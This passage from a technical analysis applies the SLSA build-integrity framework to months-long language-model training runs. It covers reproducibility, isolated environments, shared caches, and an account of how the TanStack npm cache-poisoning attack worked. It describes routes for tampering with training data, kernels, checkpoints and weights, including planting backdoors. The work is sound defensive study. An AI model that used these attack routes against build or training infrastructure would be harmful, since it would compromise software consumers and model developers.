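SLSA's contributors gave their main reason in the notes to version 1.0. They expected that addressing concerns about version 0.1 might force incompatible changes to hermetic builds, the source requirements and the rules for administrators. They did not name those concerns in that passage. They preferred to release a small, stable specification within a reasonable time, and called it "less ambitious" than its predecessor.

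Joshua Lock, a member of the specification team, had recommended this course the year before in *1.0 proposal and next steps* (Lock, 2022). He wanted the next release to signal that SLSA was ready for adoption, and thought the team could do so most confidently with Levels 1 to 3 alone. The message contains no technical objection to hermetic or reproducible builds. Lock suggested keeping a draft with Level 4 on the website so that its absence from the release would not surprise people who knew the old levels.

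The split into tracks is also well documented, but it doesn't fully explain why hermetic and reproducible builds were dropped. In the announcement of the first release candidate, SLSA (2023) criticized the single scale because an improvement in one area earned no recognition until the other areas caught up. A project with an excellent build system could not reach Level 4 without two-person code review. That is a good reason to move the source requirements elsewhere. But hermeticity and reproducibility are build requirements, so they could have formed the top level of the new build track, and the announcement mentioned plans for a Build Level 4.

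The work of changing every build was probably another reason, although this is an inference. A platform operator can isolate builds once for all its customers, but a hermetic build also needs each producer to find and declare everything the build uses. SLSA's guiding principles recommend separate levels where progress needs "infrastructure work plus user behavior changes", and version 1.0 put nearly all the work above Level 1 on the platform. The contributors cited ease of adoption when they renamed, merged and removed smaller requirements, but not when they deferred Level 4.

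The release candidate's announcement listed the removal of "build as code" among the only substantive changes to the requirements, whereas the notes to version 1.0 called the requirement redundant. The removal is substantive for training. The old Level 3 required the configuration to come from version control, but staff may now enter a learning rate in the launch command, provided the provenance records it.

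### The case for independent rebuilders

A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same inputs gives the same output, bit for bit. It is *verified* reproducible if two or more independent platforms have run it and got the same output. A producer can claim that a build is reproducible without anyone checking, so only verified reproducibility gives a consumer evidence that no single platform tampered with the output.

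David A. Wheeler, in *Add verified reproducible builds, maybe as SLSA 5*, argued that it was a mistake to omit the check of rebuilding software and comparing the results. He objected that SLSA's early proposal relied on build systems that nobody could subvert, when no such systems exist and attackers had just subverted the one at SolarWinds. Hardening a platform reduces the risk, but consumers still depend on that platform. A second platform would have built SolarWinds' Orion software from the official source code without the backdoor, so the digests of the two builds would have differed. The same comparison could expose a dishonest administrator, whom Level 3 does not cover, as long as that person had no access to the second platform.

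Wheeler also considered reproducibility achievable for most software. The usual obstacles are timestamps, which developers can set to a fixed value, and items that the build processes in arbitrary order, which they can sort. The Apache Software Foundation recommends reproducible builds for all its releases and requires them for projects that build and sign on an automated service. Those projects must document when and how somebody independently rebuilds the files, and must follow that procedure for each release.

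SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* accept part of Wheeler's case. A well-designed system of independent rebuilders can satisfy every requirement of the build levels, but SLSA treats it as one option among several because:

- it does not address threats to the source, the dependencies or the distribution of the finished file;
- the rebuilders may share a weakness, for instance if they all run the same vulnerable software;
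- some builds are hard to make reproducible;
- closed-source producers would have to show their code to several outside parties or develop several independent rebuilders of their own, which is "likely prohibitively expensive".

The first objection is true but applies equally to isolation and signatures, neither of which stops every kind of attack. The last two are stronger reasons against a universal requirement. However, SLSA gives no cost figures, and a closed-source company such as SolarWinds could still find one extra in-house rebuilder worthwhile for its most valuable product.

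These objections explain why SLSA has never required *verified* reproducible builds, but they cannot on their own explain why the fourth level was dropped. SLSA published nearly the same list alongside version 0.1, when Level 4 still included reproducible builds. The version 1.2 answer repeats the objections but drops the sentence that tied reproducibility to Level 4.

Even open-source projects sometimes struggle with the weaker property. In *Best Practices badge criterion build_reproducible*, Wheeler reported complaints about a rule for earning the gold level of an open-source security badge. Some projects argued that differing timestamps alone do not indicate a malicious change. Wheeler was willing to relax the rule slightly if it would still counter attacks like the one on SolarWinds.

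### What a Build Level 4 might restore

SLSA's *Future directions* list four requirements from version 0.1 that a future Build Level 4 may or may not include:

- pinned dependencies, so that each build runs on exactly the same inputs;
- hermetic builds, which exclude undeclared inputs;
- a complete list of dependencies in the provenance, so that verifiers can check each one;
- reproducible builds, so that other platforms can corroborate the provenance.

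The list has not changed since the first release candidate for version 1.0. It omits the parameterless build, probably because version 1.0 leaves checking the parameters to verifiers.

Wheeler is guiding the work on Build Level 4, according to the project's tracking issue. SLSA contributors write there that they expect the level to cover the completeness of provenance, though "nothing has been decided yet". They may combine this with work on hardware-attested builds or on the operation of platforms. A requirement for a complete list of inputs therefore looks more likely to return than mandatory reproducibility.

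### Could a training run be hermetic?

A literal ban on network access would make the 60-day run impossible, because its 250 machines exchange results at every training step. But the machines form a single build environment, so the rule could reasonably block only traffic that enters or leaves that environment, such as internet traffic.

Streaming data from outside storage would still violate the rule, so the control plane would have to fetch and check the dataset before the run began. If the dataset were 100 terabytes, each machine's equal share would be 400 gigabytes, which could fit on its own disks. Any replacement machine would need a fresh copy of its share. A storage service that delivered only listed files and checked each against its digest would offer much the same protection with less copying, but it would not satisfy the old wording.

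The change to the data mixture on day 30 doesn't break the rule if it only altered the proportions of sources on the original list. Adding a new source would break the rule if the whole run were one build, but not if each run segment were its own build and declared the source at its start.

Training cannot be hermetic when a model learns by using live websites or outside services, because nobody can declare those inputs in advance. Recording the responses and listing them afterwards would make the provenance more complete, but it would not make the build hermetic. For training on a fixed collection of text, hermeticity mostly requires storage and discipline, and it would prevent a team from leaving an entire dataset out of the provenance.

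### Why two runs can give different weights

Reproducibility is harder because the order in which computers add numbers can change the result. Float32, a common 32-bit format for numbers, keeps 24 binary digits of precision. Around 10^8, the values it can represent are 8 apart, so 10^8 + 1 rounds back to 10^8. This gives two different answers to what looks like the same sum:

- (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0
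- (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1

Training involves a huge number of such additions. In a typical large run, groups of accelerators work on different portions of the data, and each group calculates a gradient, which indicates how to adjust every weight. The machines add these gradients before updating the weights. If three groups contribute 10^8, 1 and −10^8 to the gradient for one weight, adding them in that order gives 0, but adding the first and third before the second gives 1.

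Real gradients rarely differ so widely in size, and changing their order usually affects only the last digits. But the next training step starts from slightly different weights, so the discrepancy carries forward and can grow. The two finished models may perform equally well, but even a one-bit difference gives them different digests.

The order of additions can vary. Parallel threads on one chip may add to the same total in whatever order they finish. A software library may time several versions of an operation and choose the fastest, which may be a different one next time. A run that restarts on fewer machines after a fault may also group the additions differently, and the 60-day run restarts 40 times.

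Exact repetition is still possible. Wheeler's remedy of imposing an order works here too, since the same operations in the same order on the same hardware give the same result. Training frameworks such as PyTorch offer deterministic versions of many operations, but these are often slower because the hardware can no longer add each number as soon as it is ready. Assuming a 10% slowdown, the 60-day run would take 66 days and use 288,000 more accelerator-hours.

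A rebuilder would also need to know much more than the code and the data. The Reproducible Builds project's definition of a reproducible build includes "relevant attributes" of the build environment, such as dependency versions, and the project recommends keeping that set small. For training, the set could include the chip type, the number of machines, the versions of the numerical libraries, and the exact step at which staff made each of the three changes to the settings.

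The conditions for a bit-for-bit match conflict with the independence that verification requires. Two clusters with identical chips, drivers and libraries are the most likely to produce identical weights, but they also share any vulnerability in those components. Using different hardware would protect better against a shared vulnerability but make an exact match harder to obtain. An approximate comparison would avoid this problem only if its tolerance could allow rounding differences and still exclude a backdoor. Rounding differences can affect almost every weight, unlike differing timestamps, which usually occupy a few identifiable places in a file.

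### The price of a rerun

Fully rerunning the 60-day example would use 2,000 × 60 × 24 = 2.88 million accelerator-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, that would cost $5.76 million, not counting any slowdown from deterministic arithmetic. The rerun would also delay the evidence by another two months unless both runs ran at the same time.

Rerunning a single segment would take less compute than rerunning the whole training run. An average segment lasts about 35 hours and uses about 70,000 accelerator-hours. The verifier loads the segment's starting checkpoint, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. With enough hardware, several segments can run at once, because their starting checkpoints already exist. A match shows that the segment's declared inputs lead to its declared output, but it does not show whether those inputs were poisoned.

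A sample gives more protection when the attacker has altered more segments. Suppose a verifier waits until the run has finished, picks four of the 41 segments at random, and reruns them, using about 280,000 accelerator-hours. If the attacker altered one segment, the chance of catching it is 4/41, or about 10%. If the attack required altering ten segments, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 69%. For a 90% chance of catching a single altered segment, the verifier would have to rerun 37 segments, which takes nearly as much compute as repeating the whole run.

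## Fresh and isolated environments for jobs that run for months

Rerunning a segment reveals tampering only after it has happened, whereas the isolation rules at Level 3 guard against it during the build. These rules require a fresh, or ephemeral, environment, which build services routinely provide for jobs that take minutes. Such an environment gives much less protection to a training run that lasts two months.

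### How a build service starts clean

A typical service follows these steps:

1. The operator prepares an image, a file containing an operating system and common build tools, and stores it where no build can change it.
2. When a tenant starts a build, the control plane starts a virtual machine or container from the image. Anything the build writes goes into a temporary layer, so the image stays the same.
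3. The tenant's steps run. They may install packages, change system settings or let in malware.
4. The control plane copies out the finished files and deletes the environment with its temporary layer.

The next build starts from the same clean image, so malware from the previous build cannot carry over. Step 4 would have removed the scheduled task that restarted the SolarWinds malware after every reboot.

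This protection covers only what the platform deletes. Shared caches and file systems outlast the build, and so does firmware, the software built into components such as disks and network cards. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes disks at Meta that stopped accepting data because of a firmware bug. Installing a new operating system image would not have removed that bug, and it would not remove malicious firmware either.

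### Processes, containers and virtual machines

SLSA gives virtual machines, containers and sandboxed processes as examples of ways to isolate builds, without ranking them. They differ in how much two jobs on the same machine share.

| Boundary | What the jobs share | What an intruder has to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The operating system and usually many of its files | File permissions and any sandbox rules; often very little if both jobs use the same account |
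| Container | The kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory and devices | The kernel or the software that manages the containers |
| Virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor, the program that divides it up | The hypervisor, which usually exposes less to attack than a full kernel |

A container normally reaches a GPU through a driver in the shared kernel, so every container on the machine depends on that driver. A virtual machine can have its own driver and sole use of a GPU, but another tenant may have used the same physical chip recently. A job that is given whole machines doesn't share them with other jobs while it runs, but it can still share the network.

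### Time limits on hosted services

GitHub stops a job after six hours on its own machines and after five days on a self-hosted runner, which is a machine the user supplies. A whole workflow, which can contain many jobs, may last up to 35 days, including time spent waiting for approval.

GitHub introduced the five-day limit for jobs on self-hosted runners in April 2024, saying the purpose was to make runners "truly ephemeral and more secure" (*Jobs executing on self hosted runners will now timeout in 5 days*, 2024). GitHub therefore treats a short life as part of being ephemeral, although SLSA sets no maximum. The limit stops the job, but the owner must still clean the machine.

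The hypothetical 60-day run would exceed all three limits. Its average segment of 35 hours is too long for GitHub's own machines but would fit within five days. Some real segments last longer than that. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 504-GPU cluster that trained the language model Solar Open, where one training session ran for 165 hours, almost seven days, before a memory fault.

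### What an intruder can do with 58 days

SLSA includes a question about how long a compromised environment could remain active. For the package build, it could remain active for at most five minutes. For the 60-day run, it could remain active for 58 days if the run is a single build and an intruder gets in on day 2. Both environments were fresh when their builds began, so both could meet the Level 3 requirement.

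An attacker doesn't always need months. The SolarWinds malware had to replace only one file during each build, which automated malware can do in seconds. But a longer run gives an intruder time to study it, spread to other machines and wait until the final days, when less training remains to undo a change. It also gives defenders more time to notice the intruder, if they are monitoring the machines.

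*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) warns that a corrupted gradient from one machine can contaminate the weight update on all the others. The warning concerns accidental hardware errors, but a deliberately altered gradient would spread through the same calculation, so an attacker may need to compromise only one machine.

Even accidental corruption can be hard to trace. Salpekar and colleagues linked 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven machines, in investigations that took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of about two trillion had suddenly become enormous. An intruder trying to avoid detection would make smaller changes.

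### Neighbours on a shared cluster

SLSA forbids overlapping builds from influencing one another, and gives the example of a build that alters the memory of another build's process on the same machine. On a training cluster, a build could also do this from a different machine. Meta's network connects GPUs in several nearby buildings using RoCE, which lets a network card write directly into another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. An operator has to control which machines can open such connections, for example by giving each job its own virtual network.

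Lablup's cluster has physically separate networks for computation, storage and management, so saving a large checkpoint doesn't slow the exchange of gradients. Because the networks are divided by type of traffic rather than by job, two jobs running at once would still share each network.

Machines also pass from one job to another. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained on 6,144 GPUs. In each rack, the main job used 16 of the 18 machines, while the other two ran lower-priority work until the main job needed a replacement. At 64 GPUs per rack, the main job spanned 96 racks, with 192 spare machines. This keeps expensive hardware in use, but a machine may join the main run minutes after executing someone else's code. Level 3 would require the platform to remove every trace of that code before the machine joined.

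The median time to detect a failure, shut down the job and reschedule it was 5.5 minutes. A platform can start a clean container in that time, but reinstalling a physical machine would probably take longer.

Operators tend to decide how thoroughly to clean a machine based on the health of its hardware. Lablup's system resets the GPU or reboots the machine after some faults, but only restarts the session after others, such as an invalid memory access. One machine in the cluster failed in October, returned to service, and failed twice more in November. Level 3 requires a fresh environment for the next build, regardless of why the previous one stopped.

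GPU memory can also carry data from one program to the next. The driver normally reclaims a program's GPU memory when the program ends, but *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) preserves the contents by having a separate manager program own the memory. A replacement training program can then continue where the failed one stopped. In tests on up to 72 GPUs, training recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than with the best checkpointing systems tested.

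Leto does this within one job, where the replacement is supposed to inherit the state. If the manager program stayed on the machine when another build took over, the platform would violate Level 3. Ordinary leftover data is less dangerous to integrity. A driver that reclaims memory without erasing it may expose one job's data to the next, but the old data affects the next build only if its program reads that memory before writing to it.

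Schedulers can also put several users on one machine. A diagram in Lablup's report shows two sessions on the same server, one confined to half of the machine's processors and memory and the other spread across both halves. The scheduler keeps a job's resources close together for speed, which raises throughput by up to 30%, but containers still provide the isolation between the two sessions.

A neighbouring job might change a model without touching its memory. In the system that Salpekar and colleagues built, one group of machines can fail while the others continue, so some training steps use less data than planned. In tests on 256 GPUs, these failures had no significant effect on the quality of the finished model, but someone who caused them deliberately, perhaps by overloading the network, would still slightly alter the weights. It is unclear whether SLSA covers this case, because its assessment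 guidance excludes attacks on a platform's availability while its isolation rule bans any influence between overlapping builds.

### How often large runs restart

Reflection AI's main training run lasted 21.9 days, including 1.7 days when the cluster was doing other work. In the remaining 20.2 days, the job recovered from 103 interruptions, an average of one every 4.7 hours. The table compares this rate with other published rates. Its last column scales each rate to the 60-day run on 2,000 accelerators, assuming that interruptions rise in proportion to hardware and time.

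| Source of the rate | Accelerators | Published figure | Equivalent for the 60-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | 6,144 | 103 recoveries in 20.2 days | About 100 |
| Lablup | 504 | 17 failures in 55 days | About 74 |
| Meta's Llama 3, as cited by Lablup | Up to 16,384 | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | About 57 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | About 35 |

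The sources count slightly different events, so the differences between their figures may not reflect differences in reliability. The invented run's 40 interruptions are towards the low end. Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs.

### One build or several?

A run with restarts can be a single build. The tenant of the 60-day run has defined one training process and wants one set of final weights from it. Under SLSA's definition, a build runs in "a single build environment", which here covers all 250 machines. The definition does not require the same machines to be used throughout. On this reading, a restart is not a new build, just as a compiler's second attempt at a file is not.

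This reading makes the freshness requirement very weak. The platform provides a fresh environment on day 1 and then replaces only machines that fail. Even if each of the 40 interruptions removed a different machine, 210 of the original 250 would keep the same environment for the whole run. An intruder on any of those machines could stay until the end.

If each run segment is a separate build, the control plane has to set up a fresh environment after every interruption. Malware on the machines would then last only until the next restart, which comes after 35 hours on average. But if an intruder altered the weights in one segment, the checkpoint would carry them into the next. Some checkpoint formats can also contain code that runs when a program loads the file, which would let the malware itself return.

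Lablup's software already separates the container, which corresponds to SLSA's build environment, from the "session", which corresponds to the chain of builds. A failure destroys the container, but the session keeps the saved progress and resumes in new containers.

Other systems have no such boundary. ByteDance's engineers can change the training code and restart the run "without destroying the existing pod environments", where a pod is a group of containers. Across 19 large jobs, restarting without a specific repair resolved 22.7% of failures. If each of these restarts began a new build, it would inherit the previous build's environment and fail Level 3. The system that Salpekar and colleagues describe may never stop entirely, because a recovering group of GPUs copies the current state directly from GPUs that are still training.

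Treating the run as a chain of builds fits SLSA's text better, but only where the platform replaces the entire environment. In that case the control plane creates an environment, supplies the inputs and starts the steps, which is how a build begins in SLSA's model. An in-place restart does not meet that description, so the work after it belongs to the same build as the work before it. The 60-day run could therefore contain between one and 41 builds, depending on how the operator handles restarts.

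Separate builds also make it easier to recover from a break-in. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a training run in which the team returned to an earlier checkpoint several times and discarded the work that followed. In the first phase, 69% of the sudden rises in training error occurred on these discarded branches and never affected the released model. A company that found an intruder could likewise return to a checkpoint from before the break-in, provided it also replaced the machines. If the whole run were one build, the only clean environment to return to would be the one from day 1.

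An operator can renew the environment without waiting for a failure. ByteDance applies less urgent code changes at the next interruption, or after 24 hours by default if none occurs, and a similar rule could trigger a complete rebuild. Reflection AI says a typical restart takes about an hour, including the time the run needs to regain its speed. It planned one relaunch to install accumulated fixes for the last 20% of training steps.

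With a five-day limit like GitHub's, the 60-day run would need at most 11 additional restarts. At an hour each, they would use 22,000 accelerator-hours, or about 0.8% of the run's total. Creating the new environments would add some time. Salpekar and colleagues found that returning every GPU to Meta's internal cloud and requesting replacements took up to five minutes, which is too long to repeat every 18 minutes but negligible every five days. The limit would also prevent an intruder from staying on a machine for more than five days, unless the same weakness let them back in.

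## Caches and storage shared between builds

Restarting the 60-day run every five days would give it clean machines but would not clear the storage they share. Builds save time by reusing files from earlier builds, and a fresh environment that reads those files can be affected by whatever an earlier build put in them. Level 3 therefore has a separate rule for caches. SLSA also lists caches among the five elements of a platform that consumers should assess, along with external parameters, the control plane, build environments and outputs.

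A build cache stores results that later builds can reuse. Before a slow step, such as compiling a file, the build tool computes a key, usually a digest of the step's inputs. If the cache has an entry under that key, the tool copies the entry and skips the step. Otherwise, it runs the step and stores the result under that key.

At Level 3, no build may put false entries into a cache that another build uses, an attack known as cache poisoning. A build's output must be identical whether or not it uses the cache, so emptying the cache should only slow the next build. Provenance depends on this requirement because the provenance for a build that reads the cache contains that build's parameters but need not include the builds that filled the cache.

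### When a key omits an input

Suppose a cluster caches the results of a data preparation step. The step removes documents from websites on a block list, then splits the remaining text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Its output depends on the raw text, the version of the token splitter and the block list, but the engineer who wrote the caching code left the block list out of the cache key. The keys below are invented and shortened.

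| | Small experiment | Main training run |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Collection T | Collection T |
| Token splitter | Version 3 | Version 3 |
| Block list | Empty | 40,000 websites |
| Key from text and splitter only | a71c | a71c |
| Key from all three inputs | 5e08 | c2f4 |
| Correct result | Unfiltered tokens | Filtered tokens |

The experiment runs first and stores its unfiltered tokens under a71c. The main run then computes the same key, finds the entry and loads those tokens. Its provenance records the approved block list, but the model trains on documents that the list should have removed. In SLSA's terms, the provenance gives parameters P for an artifact that P would not have produced. This can happen without an attack, but someone who wanted this result could also start the experiment on purpose.

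Adding the block list to the key prevents the mix-up. The main run would then compute the key c2f4, find no cached result and do the filtering itself. Builds with the same key would have the same inputs, so a deterministic step would produce the same tokens in each. SLSA recommends that a key cover the "transitive closure" of all inputs, meaning the inputs, everything they depend on, and so on.

The second condition of this argument is that the entry under a key must be the result of the inputs the key describes. If a build can write any content under any key, it can compute the main run's key, c2f4, and store poisoned tokens there. Jack Hsu of Nx, a company that sells a caching service, lists both conditions in *Can You Trust Your Build Cache?*: the key must describe the artifact, and only trusted builds may write under it. Signing entries does not replace a complete key, because a signature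 identifies who produced an entry, not which inputs went into it.

Hsu reports that his company tested several widely used open-source projects and often found that editing a file used in the build left the cache key unchanged. He gives no count, and his company sells a product that detects the problem. Nx's *Build Cache Poisoning via Untrusted Pull Requests* describes how an attacker can exploit the flaw when a team keeps its cache in ordinary shared storage. Builds of a proposed change and of the main branch can compute the same key, and whichever build finishes first supplies the entry for both.

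*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) provides better evidence on machine learning. It examines 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that splits a machine-learning pipeline into stages and reruns a stage only if one of its declared inputs has changed. The study replayed 38,083 recorded changes to these projects and compared each stage's declared inputs with the code and settings it appeared to use.

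Reuse avoided 83.4% of stage executions. But in 3.3% of changes, DVC's rule would have reused at least one stage whose undeclared code or settings had changed, and 31% of the projects had this problem at least once. The researchers checked 40 of these cases by hand and confirmed a missing declaration in 36. In 14 of them, the change had plausibly altered the stage's output, which suggests that about 1.2% of all changes led to a materially wrong reuse. Automatically declaring the code files that each stage imports reduced the rate of outdated reuse from 3.3% to 0.4%, and reuse still avoided 81.6% of executions.

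These were accidents in public projects, which may be less careful than a company training a large model. The method also misses some dependencies, such as files whose names the program computes, so the true rate could be higher. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried to confirm the effect by rerunning 40 flagged stages, but only three completed with consistent results, and the output changed in one. Their figures are stronger evidence that people forget to declare inputs than that the omissions change results.

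A hermetic build would expose most such omissions, because a step that could read only its declared inputs would fail if it needed any others. The build track no longer requires hermetic builds, but its cache rule restores part of that requirement, because a platform that lets builds share the result of a step must account for everything that could affect that result.

### The TanStack attack of May 2026

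TanStack is a collection of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, two of each. According to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the attacker did not modify the project's release job. TanStack published a postmortem by Tanner Linsley the same day, and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces it with a detailed timeline.

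The attacker initially had no right to change TanStack's code. That morning, the attacker opened a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project. One of TanStack's automated jobs then built the proposed code to measure its size. The job's author had tried to give it read-only permissions, but those permissions did not restrict writing to the cache, so the attacker's code could fill a cache entry that the release job would later look up. The job saved the entry at 11:29. Two minutes later the attacker emptied and closed the pull request, but the poisoned entry remained in the cache.

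Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job restored the cache as designed, and the malicious code ran inside the job. The release job had permission to obtain an identity token, a temporary credential that proves to npm which project and job a request comes from. The malicious code used this token to publish packages directly. The job's own publishing step never ran, because the malware had broken the tests that came before it. A second merge soon afterwards started another release job, which restored the same cache entry and published the second set.

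An outside researcher reported the attack about 20 minutes later. By then, anyone who had installed an affected version had to assume that the malware had copied their passwords and access keys. The malware also looked for other packages each victim maintained and republished them with the same code inside. According to SLSA, the attack affected more than 170 packages in all. One victim was Grafana Labs, a monitoring software company. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the damage was limited to the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

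The malicious packages had valid attestations, which correctly named the official repository, the official release job and GitHub's hosted machines. A consumer who compared these details with the expected values would have found no difference. In the axios attack six weeks earlier, the malicious versions had no provenance, which a consumer could have noticed.

The postmortem identifies three weaknesses and argues that the attacker needed all of them: a job that ran outsiders' code with the project's privileges, a cache shared between that job and the release job, and a token that code in the release job could access. SLSA matches the attack to three of Level 3's guarantees.

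| Level 3 guarantee | What happened at TanStack |
|---|---|
| No build can put false entries into another build's cache | A job running an outsider's code filled an entry that the release job restored |
| No build can influence the environment of a later one | The attacker's code reached the release job's machine through that entry |
| No build can reach the platform's secrets | Code in the release job took the identity token that npm's signing process relied on |

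The first two rows describe the same event under two rules. The third row is more debatable because the platform issued the token for the job to use. Keeping signing identities away from build steps is a separate problem from caching.

The key in this case depended on the project's list of packages, which was the same in both jobs, but not on the outsider's code that had tampered with the stored copies. A key that also depended on this code would have differed between the two jobs. However, a job on GitHub Actions chooses its own keys, so code that controls a job could still try to store its files under the release job's key. To enforce the rule, the platform itself has to compute the keys or keep separate caches for trusted and untrusted jobs.

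### Whether a Level 3 build had failed

Several accounts of the attack said the malicious packages had valid provenance at Build Level 3. One of them, *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), published two days after the attack by the software support company HeroDevs, added that cryptographic signing had "worked exactly as designed". If the builds had met Level 3, the attack would be a serious failure of the level that SLSA recommends for most releases.

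SLSA's maintainers replied that the attestations were genuine but their level was too low. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which does not require isolation between builds. The maintainers wrote that a platform meeting the Level 3 rules would have stopped the cache poisoning the attack depended on.

TanStack's release job did not meet Level 3 under the text of the specification, because it restored a poisoned cache and the Level 3 rule names cache poisoning. An attestation also cannot be "valid at Level 3" by itself, since the verifier assigns the level to the builder from its own table. A correct table would have listed npm's provenance at Level 2 both before and after the attack.

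According to the postmortem, a security researcher, Adnan Khan, had described this kind of cache poisoning on GitHub Actions in 2024. Anyone assessing the platform against the Level 3 rules could therefore have found the problem two years before the attack. This matters because if a platform lost its level whenever someone broke into it, no attack could ever count against the level. Since the weakness was already public, the maintainers were not just redefining the level in hindsight.

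Their claim about prevention is harder to test because their reply does not name a service on which anyone tried the same attack and failed. They describe GitHub's present route to Level 3, in which a project must call a shared build procedure that someone else controls, and acknowledge that this moves the point of trust without removing it. A stricter policy would also have helped TanStack's users little in practice, because a consumer who required Level 3 would have rejected both the malicious versions and every genuine TanStack release with the same Level 2 provenance.

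The maintainers also concede that a platform can accurately record what ran but "cannot vouch for" whether the result was free of tampering. If an attacker's code runs inside the official pipeline, the provenance is still true, so checking its contents will not reveal the problem. SLSA also does not cover the unsafe job that let the attacker in.

Level 3 would have stopped this attack by blocking the route through the cache, because the attacker needed every step to succeed. It would not stop malicious code that arrives in a dependency, as in the event-stream case. At Level 3, such code could not plant entries in another build's cache or steal the platform's signing key, but it could alter the package being built, and the platform would then sign accurate provenance for the altered package.

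Two checks outside the build levels could have caught the compromised TanStack packages. The first is an alert for packages published by failed jobs. Both release jobs failed, so this alert would have worked within minutes, but standard SLSA tools do not check whether the publishing job failed. TanStack acknowledged that an attacker who had not broken the tests might have gone unnoticed for hours longer, as InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* also reports. The second check is an independent rebuild, which would not have used TanStack's cache and so would have produced packages that differed from the published ones.

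TanStack's own response was more drastic. It replaced the trigger that had run outsiders' code and, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, switched off all its GitHub Actions and package caches. For a JavaScript library, this adds some minutes to each release.

An attacker had used the same method 17 months earlier, in December 2024, against Ultralytics, which publishes a popular machine-learning library for detecting objects in images. The attacker used pull requests to poison the project's GitHub Actions cache. Two releases on the Python Package Index, the main registry for Python packages, then contained a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. The attacker added the program during the build, so people reading the source code in the repository would not have found it.

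### What a training cluster keeps between builds

A training cluster depends on stored files far more than a package build does, and its operator cannot simply stop using them. The risk from each store depends largely on who can write to it and whether the training program checks what it reads. The table describes common arrangements, though these vary between clusters.

| Store | Who can usually write | Check on reading |
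|---|---|---|
| Package cache | The user's own jobs; for a shared mirror, its administrators | A digest, if the team has pinned one; usually none for libraries already installed |
| Compiled-kernel cache | Any job with access to the directory | Usually only that an entry exists under the key |
| Preprocessed datasets | Data engineers, preparation jobs and often the whole research group | Often a checksum for accidental damage |
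| Shared file system | Any job whose account has permission | Checksums for disk and network faults |
| Checkpoint directory | The training run, and any person or job using the same account | Names and sizes of the stored arrays; a digest only if the team adds one |

Package caches are the best protected of the five. A team can list the digest of every library and container image it uses, and the installer can refuse any file that does not match, so it doesn't matter who filled the cache. This protection ends once the library is installed. Many teams install their libraries once, in a directory shared by all their jobs, and Python does not compare those files with a trusted digest when a program loads them. A job that can write to this directory can change the code that the next job runs.

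A compiled-kernel cache holds kernels, which are small programs that the training software has compiled for the accelerators. Each kernel is stored under a key that typically covers its source code, the compiler version and the type of chip, so accidental mix-ups should be uncommon. But the training software generally loads whatever is stored under the key without verifying it. An altered kernel could therefore return slightly wrong gradients on every machine that loaded it, even though the source code and data remained as approved.

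Some of these caches also record which version of an operation ran fastest, and a run that reuses another job's choice may finish with different weights. Such a difference breaks the rule, read literally, that the output must be the same with or without the cache, even if nobody has tampered with anything. A build whose results vary from run to run even without a cache cannot pass a literal comparison, so for training the rule makes sense only as a ban on influence from other builds.

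The simplest remedy is to give each build its own kernel cache, which starts empty. If the 60-day run discarded its cache at each of the 40 restarts and took ten minutes to recompile everything, recompilation would use about 13,300 accelerator-hours, or 0.5% of the total. The ten minutes is an assumption, but a delay several times longer would still be acceptable.

Preprocessed datasets take too much computation to recreate at every restart, and many people have good reasons to write to them. File formats for training data often include a checksum, a short number used to detect damage from a failing disk. A checksum does not protect against an intruder, who can change the data and compute a new checksum to match. A cryptographic digest has the same weakness if the intruder can edit the file that holds it, so the external parameters should fix the list of digests, as described earlier.

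Checking takes little computation at this scale. A machine computing digests at one gigabyte per second would need less than seven minutes in total, spread over 60 days, for its 400-gigabyte share of a 100-terabyte dataset. A program that reads small pieces from the middle of large files needs a digest for each piece, which makes the list longer but leaves the amount of computation about the same.

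The shared file system often contains all the other stores, as well as the training code and its settings. It controls access by user account, so it does not separate two jobs that run under the same account. This conflicts with Level 3, which requires isolation between builds of the same project. A researcher's small experiment may be able to overwrite the main run's files even if the two jobs never share a machine. Earlier jobs can also affect a fresh container if it mounts the same home directory, because any program that reads its settings from there will pick up what those jobs left behind.

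Hsu recommends that protected branches never read anything that less trusted builds could have written, and the same separation suits a cluster. The main run would have its own account and read datasets that only approved preparation jobs can change. Experiments could read the same datasets but would write to a separate area that the main run never uses. Researchers would lose some convenience, because an authorized person would have to deliberately move any experimental result into the main run.

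Checkpoint directories need different treatment from caches. Losing a cache slows the build, while losing the latest checkpoint also discards a state that retraining might not reproduce exactly. If the whole run is one build, the platform must keep every other build from writing to its checkpoints. If each segment of the run is a separate build, one build deliberately passes the checkpoint to the next.

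In both cases, training programs commonly restart from whichever checkpoint is marked as the latest. The label doesn't verify the content, so anyone who can write to the directory can add a file or move the label, and the program will load the substituted checkpoint. Comparing the file with a digest recorded by the previous segment would prevent this, provided the training account cannot edit the record. If a one-terabyte checkpoint were divided among 250 machines, each would check four gigabytes, which takes about four seconds at the same speed.

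## Human intervention while a build is running

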